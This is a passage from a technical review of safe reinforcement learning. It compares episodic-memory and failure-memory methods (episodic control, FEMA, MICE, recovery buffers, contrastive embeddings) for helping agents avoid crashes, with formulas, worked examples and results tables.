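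Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For patients who died, they found that 12% of the treatments reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. The estimates also showed serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the doctors intervened.

No doctor used these estimates to choose treatments, so the study does not show that avoiding the flagged treatments would have saved lives. Doctors give riskier treatments to sicker patients, and a model without all of the doctors' information could attribute the effects of the illness to the treatment. Whether a patient's condition counts as a medical dead end also depends on which treatments doctors tried, since the records contain no evidence about others.

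*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) applies the same idea to Recovery RL by estimating risk under the safest possible policy instead of the current one. Escapable states then have a risk of 0. If every dead end leads to failure within $H$ steps, each has a risk of at least $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{H-1}$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$ and $H = 6$, any threshold between 0 and 0.33 separates dead ends from escapable states. The paper proves that this leaves the agent more room to explore than Recovery RL, which can mistake safe but little-explored states for dead ends. The proof assumes exact risk estimates, which an agent does not have early in training, when it most needs them.

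### Off-policy safe learning in 2026

Learning from a replay buffer should suit safe exploration, because an agent that reuses each failure needs fewer of them. Yet most methods for learning under cost limits still train only on fresh data, partly because training on stored data can produce cost estimates that are too low. The policy is trained to choose actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to choose those whose cost the critic underestimates.

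*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents a method called COX-Q. Several critics each predict a range of possible total costs, and the method pools these predictions and discards the lowest ones. When exploring, the agent shifts its action towards higher estimated reward. If the estimated cost is already above the limit, it chooses a direction that does not raise the cost, and if a full step would exceed the limit, it takes a shorter one.

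In simulated driving, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with four other methods. CPPOPID learns only from fresh data. SACLag and CAL learn from a replay buffer, and CAL also uses deliberately high cost estimates. ORAC, which they gave the same critics as COX-Q, explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration. Each method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes. Collisions and departures from the road counted as unsafe events.

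| Method | Unsafe events in training: overtaking / intersection / T-junction | Collisions in testing: overtaking / intersection / T-junction |
|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 3,697 / 4,969 / 5,513 | 331 / 183 / 195 |
| SACLag | 1,570 / 1,755 / 1,965 | 194 / 33 / 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 739 / 1,675 | 186 / 23 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 3,589 / 3,837 | 97 / 18 / 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 1,123 / 1,794 | 99 / 12 / 21 |

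Every method with a replay buffer had fewer unsafe events in training than CPPOPID. COX-Q had at most about half as many as ORAC. It also avoided ORAC's problem of waiting too long, which caused 887 of ORAC's 2,000 overtaking tests to run out of time. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training in all three scenarios, but it was not the safest method in testing, where its cars collided more often. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so small differences mean little. Even CAL had at least 739 unsafe events in each scenario, which is too many for training in a real car.

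The results differ in tasks where the agent may exceed a speed or touch a hazard several times and only the total cost per episode counts. In a benchmark of running robots, where any excess speed incurs an immediate cost, COX-Q kept its training cost near the limit. In a navigation benchmark with scattered hazards, it exceeded the limit early in training, and its exploration rule made little difference compared with ordinary exploration. The critics underestimated the cost there because they were trained on few examples of it.

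Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, this underestimation is a bigger obstacle than how the agent explores. They suggest training the cost critic with prioritized or hindsight replay, but test neither. As with stored crashes, prioritized replay might stop maintaining the estimate once the critic has learned it. Li and colleagues also mention a correction that adds cost near unsafe states stored in memory.

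## Why standard episodic control remembers successes and discards failures

In episodic control, an agent records the return that followed each action and looks up these records when it next has to choose. One crash can therefore change its behaviour on the next visit to the same state, without the training that a safety critic would need. The standard version loses much of this advantage because it keeps only the best return each action has produced.

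### A table of best returns

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, set out the version on which most later agents build. The agent plays an episode to its end, then works backwards through it and computes the return $R_t$ that followed each step. It writes these returns into a table with one cell for each state-action pair:

$$Q^{EC}(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \begin{cases} R_t & \text{if the cell is empty} \\ \max\{Q^{EC}(s_t,a_t),\,R_t\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

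Episodic control uses the outcome of an episode, such as a crash or a win, to calculate the return for every step at once, whereas Q-learning passes the outcome back one step at a time. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the table, except on 0.5% of steps, when it acts at random.

In a state it has never visited, the agent estimates an action's value by averaging that action's values in the most similar states where it has tried it. It measures similarity between embeddings, short vectors computed from the screen image. Blundell and colleagues used 11 neighbours in Atari games and 50 in Labyrinth, a three-dimensional maze world. A single crash has little effect on such an average. If one of 50 neighbours has a return of −100 and the other 49 have +10, the estimate is +7.8.

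The table has a limited size, a million entries per action in the Atari experiments. When it is full, the agent deletes the least recently updated entry. This tends to remove failures, because the agent avoids low-value actions and so stops updating their entries, while it renews the entries for good actions each time it repeats them. The agent then estimates the value of the fatal action from neighbouring states, most of which may be safe. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rule as deleting the least recently used state. If a lookup counts as use, the record of a crash lasts as long as the agent keeps returning to that state.

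### One lucky outcome erases every crash

Suppose an action has returned +10 once and −100 nine times. The mean return is −89, but the table contains +10. If the alternative is a sure +5, the agent chooses the gamble every time, and further failures can't lower the entry.

A first failure protects the agent for a while. If the first attempt ends in a crash, the cell contains −100 and the agent switches to the sure +5. But it still acts at random on one step in 200, and it has two actions to choose from, so it retries the gamble about once in 400 visits. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, the agent needs 4,000 visits on average to get the success that permanently replaces the −100 with +10. The estimate gets worse with experience because the chance that the table contains +10 rises to 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22.

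Blundell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such a policy would be strongly risk-seeking in a stochastic environment, where the same action can have different outcomes. They also tried storing the latest return instead of the highest, which would make the agent in the example abandon the gamble after every crash. This rule made the estimates less optimistic but performed worse in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

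The rule can also keep a crash from entering the memory at all. *Continuous Episodic Control* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to tasks with continuous actions, such as motor forces. The agent compares each new experience with the closest state in memory. If the two lie within a set distance, it keeps only the experience with the higher return, so it discards a crash that happens near an earlier success. During evaluation, it copies the action of the closest stored state, whatever the return. If the only record nearby is a crash, the agent repeats the action that caused it. Yang and colleagues concede that the method cannot learn the best solution in stochastic environments. Two of their tasks come from a benchmark for safe exploration, but they rewarded the agent only for reaching the goal and did not report safety costs.

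### Why the rule works in predictable worlds

The same ten returns can justify the opposite choice. Suppose the action always leads to a junction, where turning left gives +10 and turning right ends in a crash. While exploring, the agent has turned right nine times and left once. The mean return is again −89, but an agent that has learned to turn left will get +10 from the action.

In a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result in the same state, the returns that follow an action vary only because the agent makes different choices later. The agent can get the highest return again by repeating what it did. An average would count later mistakes against the action that came before them. A table of returns cannot distinguish this case from a gamble, because it does not record whether bad luck or a later mistake caused the low returns.

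The Atari games in these experiments were deterministic, and each episode began in one of 30 starting states. Depending on the game, 10% to 60% of the state-action pairs the agent met were already in its table. Early in training, the agent learned faster than DQN, DQN with prioritized replay and A3C in all five games, although some of these algorithms later overtook it in two.

Hu, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Episodic Memory for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define how close a world is to being deterministic. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return of an action under the best policy, and $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ the highest return that good luck and good choices could produce. A world is nearly deterministic with parameter $\mu$ if, for every state and action,

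$$Q_{\max}(s,a) \le Q^*(s,a) + \mu.$$

They prove that a tabular version of their method, which also favours the best outcomes, loses at most $2\mu/(1-\gamma)$ in value compared with the best policy. For the gamble, $\mu$ is at least 99, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is at least 19,800, although the best and worst outcomes differ by only 110.

Rare failures hardly affect $\mu$. If the action paid +10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −100 in the other one, its mean would be 9.89 and $\mu$ could be as low as 0.11. The world is almost deterministic by this definition, yet the table would not record the crash. This matters little if the agent only maximises its average reward, but it is a serious problem for an agent that should never crash.

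### Averaging instead of maximising

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, replaced the maximum with an ordinary learning update. Their agent adds up the discounted rewards of the next 100 steps and uses its memory to estimate the rest:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{99} r_{t+99} + \gamma^{100}\max_{a} Q(s_{t+100},a).$$

If the memory already contains the same embedding $h$ for that action, the agent moves the stored value $Q_i$ towards the new one:

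$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(y_t - Q_i).$$

A crash can therefore lower an entry. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a single crash takes the gamble's entry from +10 to −45. Some later papers describe Neural Episodic Control as using its predecessor's maximum rule, but this formula contradicts that description.

The lookup changed as well. A neural network learns the embedding from the rewards, so that it can pick up the few pixels that matter, and the agent weights each of the 50 nearest records by

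$$k(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2 + 0.001}.$$

In the earlier example with 50 neighbours, suppose the crash is at a squared distance of 0.01 and the 49 safe records are at 0.1. The crash then has about nine times the weight of each safe record, and the estimate drops from +7.8 to about −7.

This memory can still distort or lose records of failures. The embedding network keeps training, so the same state can later produce a different vector. The agent then adds a second record instead of correcting the first, and an old lucky return can remain alongside the record of a new crash. Training also adjusts the stored embeddings and values, using batches from the latest 100,000 states, so recent successes can alter the record of an old failure nearby. When the memory is full, the agent deletes the record that has gone longest without appearing among the nearest neighbours. Records of crashes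 close to its usual route therefore last longer than those of crashes in places it now avoids.

After 10 million frames, Pritzel and colleagues' agent had a median score across 57 Atari games of 54.6% of a human player's, compared with 45.4% for the table of best returns and 22.4% for prioritized replay. By 40 million frames, prioritized replay led their agent by 89.0% to 83.3%. Neither episodic agent needs clipped rewards, so a large penalty keeps its full size in memory, whereas the DQN agents that clip rewards treat a crash as one lost point.

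In *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (Le, Karimpanal George et al., 2021), the agent stores values for whole trajectories. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, compresses the episode so far into one vector. To choose an action, the agent predicts how each possible action would change this vector and looks up the value of similar trajectories. After an episode, it moves the values of several neighbouring records part of the way towards the return it received.

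Le and colleagues tested this update on Cart-Pole with noisy rewards. They fixed the policy and compared the stored value of the starting state with its true value. The maximum rule settled on too high a value, while their update converged to the true one. When their agent reads the memory, it averages the neighbours' values on some lookups and takes the highest on others, chosen at random. The best setting took the highest value 30% of the time. If four of five equally close neighbours recorded a crash and one recorded +10, the average would be −78, but 30% of lookups would return +10.

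They also combined the memory with a DQN, using a network that sets the memory's weight in each situation. In tests on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and a lunar landing task, this hybrid earned more reward than DQN or either of the earlier episodic agents. The noise affected only the observed rewards and states, so the tests did not include an action that is sometimes safe and sometimes fatal.

### Double estimates

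Hu and colleagues' method, Generalizable Episodic Memory, trains a network on stored trajectories instead of looking up individual records. Working backwards from the end of a trajectory, it computes the target

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma \max\big(R_{t+1},\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big).$$

At each step, the target uses either the rewards that actually followed or the network's estimate, whichever is higher. If the estimate is too high by chance, the maximum tends to select it and pass the error back to earlier steps. Hu and colleagues therefore use two estimates, one to decide when to switch from actual rewards to an estimate and the other to supply the value from that point.

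This removes much of the bias from errors in the networks, but not the bias from luck in the world, because both estimates use the same observed rewards. Suppose that a corridor without rewards or choices leads to the gamble, and ignore discounting. At the gamble itself, the network learns the mean of −89. One step earlier, the target is +10 after a lucky outcome and −89 after a crash, since the estimate of −89 is higher than the actual −100. The mean of these targets is −79.1. The optimism grows with each further step, and $n$ steps before the gamble the estimate is

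$$10 - 99 \times 0.9^n.$$

At 22 steps it becomes positive, so an agent that could stay outside for a return of 0 would enter the corridor. Hu and colleagues limit the number of steps that the maximum can cover, which caps this drift. They also penalise overestimates more than underestimates, which slows it. Their theorem that the double estimate does not overestimate is consistent with the drift, because luck also raises the value used for comparison.

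They measured returns on simulated robot tasks and six Atari games, and compared estimated returns with actual ones. Without the corrections, the estimates were far too high and performance was worse, especially on tasks such as Humanoid, where mistakes easily end the episode. They did not report how often the robots fell.

### Switching between two memories

The agent in *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) keeps the table of best returns but gradually relies on it less. Before each training episode, the agent randomly chooses whether to follow the table or a DQN. The probability of choosing the table falls from 0.9 to 0.1 during training, and both learn from all episodes. During evaluation, the agent uses whichever has had the higher average return over its last 50 training episodes.

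Yang and colleagues motivate switching with an example in which one action returns +20 or −10 with equal probability and the other always returns +10. The table stores +20 for the first action, so the agent takes the gamble. Q-learning eventually learns that the gamble averages +5 and chooses the sure +10. Switching lets the agent benefit from the table's speed early on, but it does not correct the table, which still controls one episode in ten at the end of training. If the agent took a gamble with a 90% chance of a crash in each of those episodes, it would crash in 9% of training episodes at that stage, even after the DQN had learned to avoid the gamble.

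### What the experiments counted

Several of these experiments included an obvious failure that the researchers could have counted, but they reported only rewards or completed episodes.

| Task | Possible failure | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|
| Forage and Avoid, Blundell and colleagues | Touching a lemon (−1) | Average reward |
| Maze with a trap, Le and colleagues | Entering the trap (−2) or hitting a wall (−1) | Average reward and completed episodes |
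| WindyGrid, Yang and colleagues | Entering a trap with a large penalty | Return |
| Asterix, Yang and colleagues | Touching an enemy, which is fatal | Return |

In Forage and Avoid, the agent also earns +1 for each apple it collects. The episodic agent needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a reward that A3C needed over 40 million to reach. But an agent that collects ten apples and five lemons earns as much as one that collects five apples and no lemons, so we can't tell from this result which agent avoided lemons better.

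The returns in Asterix at least fit the expected bias. The table of best returns plateaued below the DQN, and training the DQN on episodes controlled by the table made it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that the table keeps runs in which the agent survived by luck, even though a single wrong move usually kills the agent.

In Le and colleagues' trap maze, the trap moves in each episode. Their agent earned the most reward and completed the most episodes, while the agent that kept a table of best returns started well but became unstable as its memory filled. DQN learned to avoid the walls and the trap by staying in the maze, so it completed few episodes. If Le and colleagues had ranked the agents by how rarely they fell into the trap, DQN might have come first.

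## Looking up past failures before acting

An episodic memory can store failures instead of best returns. The agent embeds and stores the states in which an episode went wrong, usually with the actions it took there. In later episodes, it embeds its current state and searches the memory for the nearest records. If any are close enough, it either replaces the action it was about to take or adds a penalty to the step. Replacing the action can prevent a crash immediately, but a penalty, like the one in intrinsic fear, has no effect until training has changed the policy.

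How well this works depends largely on which situations the embedding places close together. Suppose one car is ten metres from a wall and moving at 5 kilometres per hour, and another is at the same spot but moving at 100. An embedding that reflects mainly position would place the two close together, so the record of the fast car's crash would also lead the agent to stop the slow car. An embedding that preserved every detail might not match that crash even to the same approach in different light.

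### A memory of safe states

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, stored safe states, so that the absence of a match serves as the warning. Each record, or case, contains a state $s_j$, the action to take there and an estimate of the return. The agent measures the distance $d$ from its current state to the nearest case and computes a risk:

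$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s,s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the risk is 0, the agent uses the action from the nearest case. If the risk is 1, a baseline controller takes over. The designer must supply this controller, which should be safe but may be mediocre.

The agent first learns to imitate this controller. Whenever it has no stored case within a distance $\theta$ of its current state, it calls the controller and stores the answer as a new case. García and Fernández set $\theta$ to the average distance that the controller covers in one step. In a car-parking task, the agent relied almost entirely on its own cases after 40 to 50 trials and had no collisions while collecting them. Without the threshold, an agent that always copied the nearest case in helicopter hovering still crashed continually after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases,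 because small errors took it to states where even the nearest case was a poor guide.

It then tries to improve on the controller by adding a little random noise to the stored actions. It keeps a change only if the result was better than expected and the whole episode earned nearly as much reward as the best one so far. García and Fernández concede that accidents can happen in this phase, and recommend starting with very little noise. A crash is normally not stored in memory, because its episode earns too little reward to meet the second condition. The controller protects the agent in unfamiliar states, but nothing stops the agent from repeating a noisy manoeuvre that once led from a familiar state to a crash.

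If the threshold $\theta$ is too large, the agent treats unfamiliar and possibly dangerous states as known. When the memory stores failures instead, a threshold that is too small makes the agent miss dangers similar to those it has recorded.

### Avoiding the actions that came before a fall

*Learning From Failures* (Miao, 2026) presents Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA), a method designed for robots whose early training consists mostly of short episodes that end in a fall or collision. When an episode ends this way, the agent stores its last $K$ transitions, each with the discounted return $H$ from that step to the end of the episode.

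A network encodes the state and the action separately, then combines them into a joint embedding. An additional output, called the risk head, learns to predict the negative return, $-H$, from this embedding. The target is rescaled within each batch, and a lower return means a higher risk. In a task that gives a reward of 1 per step for staying upright, a transition ten steps before the fall has a return of about 10 and the last one has a return of about 1, so the predicted risk rises as the fall approaches. But in a task that gives a reward of -0.1 per step and no penalty for falling, the earliest transition would have the lowest return and therefore the highest predicted risk. The risk head also trains only on failed episodes, so it learns to tell late stages of a fall from early ones but sees no examples of safe walking.

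Before acting, the agent samples $N$ candidate actions from its policy, usually 5 or 10. It finds the stored states within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one and keeps the few records with the lowest returns. Each candidate then receives the score

$$S_i = D_i - \lambda_{\text{risk}}\,\rho_i,$$

where $D_i$ is the combined distance from the candidate's joint embedding to those of the retrieved records and $\rho_i$ is the risk head's prediction. The agent executes the candidate with the highest score.

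Suppose a two-legged robot is tipping forward, and that in the most similar stored states it took a long step and fell. It considers three actions, with the following made-up values:

| Candidate | $D_i$ | $\rho_i$ | Score, $\lambda_{\text{risk}} = 1$ | Score, $\lambda_{\text{risk}} = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long step | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.3 | −0.55 |
| Short step | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sharp lean backwards | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

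With $\lambda_{\text{risk}} = 1$, the robot takes the short step. With 0.5, it throws itself backwards, because this action differs most from the remembered mistake. An action can differ from every recorded mistake and still be a mistake, so distance from past mistakes is a poor guide on its own. The remembered long step may not have been the mistake, since the robot may already have been unable to recover when it took that step.

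Miao added FEMA to three learning algorithms and tested them on four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the best average return over five random seeds, without and with FEMA. The percentage in brackets is the reported gain in sample efficiency, which appears to measure how much sooner the agent with FEMA reached the plain algorithm's best return.

| Task | SAC | PPO | CrossQ |
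|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,291 → 5,429 (34%) | 903 → 1,103 (2%) | 6,267 → 6,970 (49%) |
| Walker2d | 4,103 → 4,729 (62%) | 4,005 → 4,539 (45%) | 4,581 → 5,027 (47%) |
| Hopper | 3,278 → 3,404 (45%) | 2,434 → 3,240 (25%) | 3,304 → 3,476 (51%) |
| Ant | 4,175 → 4,758 (18%) | 229 → 428 (12%) | 4,876 → 5,083 (8%) |

The average return improved in all twelve comparisons, and the mean gain in sample efficiency was 33%. Some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. For example, PPO with FEMA gained 200 points on Humanoid, with a spread of ±599. PPO's updates are also based on the assumption that each action was sampled from its own policy. FEMA breaks this assumption by selecting among several candidate actions, and it doesn't correct for this.

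Miao does not report the number of falls, but it can be estimated from the episode lengths. Between steps 200,000 and 300,000 on Humanoid, episodes averaged 829 steps for CrossQ with FEMA and 431 for plain CrossQ, with a limit of 1,000. If these averages describe a typical run, those 100,000 steps contained about 121 episodes with FEMA and 232 without, which are also the largest possible numbers of falls. Given the 1,000-step limit, an average of 431 means that at least 57% of the plain agent's episodes ended early, or at least 132 falls. The agent with FEMA therefore fell less often in this period, and possibly far less often. The estimate covers only one algorithm on one task during part of early training.

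The similarity threshold made a large difference on Hopper. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent rarely found a relevant failure and learned much more slowly at first. With 0.50, it matched so many states that it became too cautious, and its best return was much lower than with the chosen value of 0.03. Using only the retrieved records with the lowest returns also made the agent less cautious. Sampling more candidates did not reliably help. Updating the memory after every 200 or 300 failures instead of every 100 hurt performance later in training.

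To test FEMA on hardware, Miao trained a two-legged robot to climb stairs with 10-centimetre steps, using PPO with FEMA in 4,096 parallel simulations. The simulations shared one memory, which the agent updated after every 2,500 failures, and the threshold was 0.20. The real robot reached the top in about 7 seconds. Plain PPO did not learn to climb reliably in the same number of iterations and did badly when Miao transferred it to another simulator, so he did not try it on the robot. A policy trained with FEMA can therefore work on a real robot, but the evidence that FEMA improves on plain PPO here comes from simulation.

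### Adding a cost near remembered danger

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the lookup to correct a safety critic that underestimates costs, a problem that also affected COX-Q. Their method is called Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE).

The bias arises even if the critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates, which the agent follows, is 8 three times out of four and 12 once, so it averages 9. With ten such actions it would average almost exactly 8. In general, for an error $\epsilon$ with mean zero,

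$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\,(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon)\big] \le \min_{a} Q_C(s,a).$$

The critic uses these low estimates as targets for earlier states, so the error spreads to them. Gao and colleagues found that two established methods consistently underestimated the cost when compared with the average over 1,000 episodes.

To counteract this, MICE stores states in which the environment charged a cost. A fixed random matrix compresses each state $s$ into a shorter vector $f(s)$ in a way that roughly preserves distances. The agent finds the $k$ stored states nearest to its current one and computes an extra cost, which Gao and colleagues call the intrinsic cost:

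$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}},$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour and $\xi = 0.001$. With $k = 10$, the value used in the experiments, the largest possible cost is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. If all ten neighbours are at a squared distance of 0.001, each term is one half and the cost is $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$. At a squared distance of 0.1, it drops to 0.31. A tenfold increase in distance thus removes most of the warning, although there is no sharp threshold as in FEMA. The agent normalises these values before using them.

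The critic adds the intrinsic cost to the environment's cost $c^E$ in its target:

$$c^E + \beta c^I + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s',a')\big].$$

The agent compares the critic's cost estimates with the discounted costs of its recent episodes. The weight $\beta$ rises when the estimates were too low and falls when they were too high.

The rule for $\beta$ also weakens the warning over time. After the $n$-th update, the agent multiplies the corrected weight by $\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no further error to correct, the rule, taken literally, would reduce $\beta$ to under 1% of its initial value after 30 updates. Even if the critic underestimates the cost again, the new correction is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, which is about 0.007 after 500 updates. Gao and colleagues include this factor to prove that the critic converges to the true cost. Using it assumes that the critic will no longer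 need the memory by then, which is questionable for a network that can forget.

They also derive a limit on the expected cost after an update:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the permitted cost, $I$ the total discounted intrinsic cost after weighting by $\beta$, $\varphi$ the permitted size of a policy update, and $\epsilon_C$ the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. The memory tightens the bound by $I$. But with the settings used in the experiments, the last term is about $1400\,\epsilon_C$, the same factor that weakened the guarantee for conservative safety critics. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.02, this term alone exceeds the permitted cost of 25.

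The experiments covered four navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe learning, and four MuJoCo tasks in which robots run under a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds. In Safety Gym, MICE exceeded the permitted cost much less than the earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. In the MuJoCo tasks, its average cost stayed below the permitted level throughout training. On this measure it matched two methods designed for strict safety, and it earned more reward than both.

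These are total costs per episode, as in COX-Q's running and navigation tests. The published curves therefore show that MICE can keep small, repeated costs low during learning, but not whether it can prevent rare crashes.

To test whether MICE does more than make the agent pessimistic, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three versions earned less reward, and the constant 5 led to more violations than 3. However, a constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous actions alike, so it doesn't help the agent distinguish between them. In a more demanding comparison, they used the higher of two separately trained cost estimates. This reduced the underestimation of costs but did not eliminate it, and the agent exceeded its cost limit more often than with MICE. This suggests that the memory provides a benefit beyond ordinary pessimism. They did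 not compare MICE with another warning that varies by state, such as a fear model.

### How long to remember

At each iteration, MICE fills its memory with unsafe states that the previous iteration's policy visited, and discards older ones. This casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' claim that the memory also helps agents that forget dangerous states and return to them. If an iteration lasts 20,000 steps and the agent crashes once per 100,000 steps on average, about 82% of iterations contain no crash and leave the memory empty for the next. An ordinary replay buffer of a million transitions would still hold about ten crashes. MICE therefore forgets rare failures faster than the DQN agents whose forgetting prompted much of this research.

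A short memory has an advantage in the tasks MICE was built for. Each update changes the policy only a little, so recent unsafe states are close to those the agent is about to visit. Older ones may come from a less capable policy and mark places as unsafe that the agent can now handle. In navigation tasks where the agent often touches hazards, every iteration also supplies new examples. A short memory suits frequent, minor failures better than rare disasters. For driving, where collecting new failures is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing records.

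In *Learning to Learn from Failures Using Replay*, Chen and Agrawal (2020) give each task a memory bank for failed episodes. Because a good agent produces so few failures, the bank persists between attempts and drops the oldest episode only when full. The policy reads the bank through an attention network, which learns which parts of the past episodes matter for the present decision.

In one of their test worlds, the agent has to reach a block of the right colour without being told which colour it is, and the other blocks are traps. Each failure rules out one colour, so with two traps, an agent that never repeated a mistake would need at most three attempts. The bank is empty at the start of a test, and the agent plays five episodes, storing the last frame of each failure. Its reward increased over the five episodes and was higher than with SNAIL, an earlier method that takes everything from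 the current series of attempts as input.

The agents learned faster when their banks held failures from many stages of training than when all the failures came from a few recent policies. This supports keeping a varied record, although the comparison did not isolate the effect of the failures' age. The policies also learned by copying expert demonstrations, so the experiment provides little evidence about accidents in trial-and-error learning. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) applies a similar memory-reading network directly to danger, with the aim of avoiding terminal states after only a few examples.

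### Remembering how to get out of danger

*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) describes an agent that stores actions that once led out of danger, because a record of a crash shows what to avoid but not what to do instead. The method needs a danger signal that ranges from 0 for a safe state to 1 for a failure, based on a measure such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the tilt of a block. If the signal is at least 0.5 before an action and below 0.5 after it, the agent adds the action to a safety buffer, along with selected features of the state and the reward it received.

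The buffer groups records with similar features by k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each record to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves each centre to the middle of its group. When the agent is in danger, it finds the group that matches its state. If that group contains the action the agent was about to take, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the stored action with the highest reward. For example, a robot arm about to tip over a block might retrieve the small backward movement that steadied a similar block before.

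The buffer contains only successes, so it shares a weakness with episodic control's maximum rule. If an action led out of danger once and into a crash nine times, the buffer stores the success and none of the crashes. When only a few actions are possible, a group may also eventually contain all of them, and the filter then no longer rejects any action.

Few of the studies of episodic memory count failures during learning, but Hsu and colleagues did. They compared the totals on six tasks and set the highest for each task to 1. Three are navigation tasks with traps, and in the other three a robot must not topple a block, drop a pen or crush an egg. The table leaves out the versions based on TRPO. "Penalty" is a cost penalty that the agent adjusts during training, and CPO is a method for learning under a cost limit.

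| Task | PPO | PPO + penalty | CPO | PPO + buffer | PPO + penalty + buffer | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Push a box | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Survive moving traps | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a block | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
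| Turn an egg | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The original heading for PPO with the buffer repeats the name of the version with a penalty, presumably by mistake. If so, the buffer reduced PPO's failures by 54% to 95%, depending on the task. In five of the six tasks, it also helped agents that already had a penalty, but it made no difference in the pen task. Intrinsic fear had the fewest failures in the first two tasks, though its agent earned the lowest reward in the goal task. It did much worse with moving traps. Hsu and colleagues' versions of intrinsic fear used different learning algorithms from PPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fear.

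The counts are relative, so they do not give the actual number of accidents. With the recommended number of groups, the trained agents were still far from safe, with failure rates ranging from 0.10 for pushing a block to 0.45 for reaching a goal. Part of the improvement over plain PPO may come from the danger signal, which plain PPO does not use.

Hsu and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method is restricted to a single recovery step. A car sliding towards a wall may need to steer, brake and steer back, and none of these actions alone brings the danger below 0.5. The buffer would store only the last of them. Raising the alarm earlier lowered the failure rate in most tasks, but too early an alarm can make the agent overcautious. In the block-pushing task, an earlier alarm did not reduce failures, because the wider danger zone no longer identified when the block started to tip.

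### Embeddings that separate safe from unsafe states

None of these lookups can work if the embedding places dangerous states next to harmless ones. In camera images this happens easily, because a view one step from lava differs by only a few pixels from a view two steps away. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, train an encoder $f$ to separate such views. A state counts as unsafe if the agent is already in lava or if a single action could take it there. For two images $o$ and $o'$, the encoder minimises

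$$\mathcal L = \begin{cases} \lVert f(o)-f(o')\rVert^2 & \text{if both are safe or both unsafe} \\ \max\big(0,\; 10-\lVert f(o)-f(o')\rVert^2\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This loss pulls images with the same label together and pushes images with different labels apart until they are about 3.2 apart. A second loss requires a decoder to reconstruct the image from the embedding, so the encoder cannot discard everything except the safety label.

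The agent stores up to 100 embeddings of unsafe states it has visited. At each step, it draws ten of them and computes their average distance from the embedding of its current state. If the average is below 2.5, a safety critic trained on related tasks checks the proposed action and can reject it.

Doan and colleagues added the memory to stop this critic from rejecting safe actions. The critic rejects any action whose value is below the average for that state, so unless all actions are equally good, it would reject at least one, even in the middle of an empty room. With the memory, the critic can intervene only when the agent seems to be near danger.

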